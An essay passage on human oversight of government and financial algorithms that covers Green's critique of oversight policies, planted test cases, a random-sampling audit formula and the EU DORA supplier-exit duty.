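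Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems easier to adopt. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit its case to public review. The benefits ministry described earlier would then make the crucial decision before the software arrived, while experienced officials could still judge it.

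Oversight can also be strengthened after a system is in use. Officials who record a decision before seeing the machine's answer cannot simply defer to it. Airport software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners attentive and lets managers measure how many weapons they miss. A ministry could similarly insert wrongly decided claims among those its officials review.

Checking a few cases thoroughly may also be better than signing all of them. If a system wrongly decides a share *e* of its cases, and an official examines *n* cases chosen at random, then

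Chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If software makes mistakes in 5 per cent of cases, a random sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. Two officials could review that many properly in a month, even if the software decided 100,000 claims in that time. Random checks can reveal a pattern of mistakes but do not catch every one, so they suit benefits, loans and hiring, where somebody can correct the other decisions afterwards. They are useless for a missile launch, where the only protection is to keep the process slow enough for a person to think. A rule that both sides accept therefore matters more in war than in a ministry.

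All these methods need officials who can still do the work themselves. The closest thing to a legal duty to keep such people is in European finance. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function, either by moving to another supplier or by bringing the work in-house. Regulators could extend that duty to hospitals and ministries that depend on AI. However, a bank can currently satisfy it by switching from one company's AI to another's, without employing anyone who could do the work by hand.
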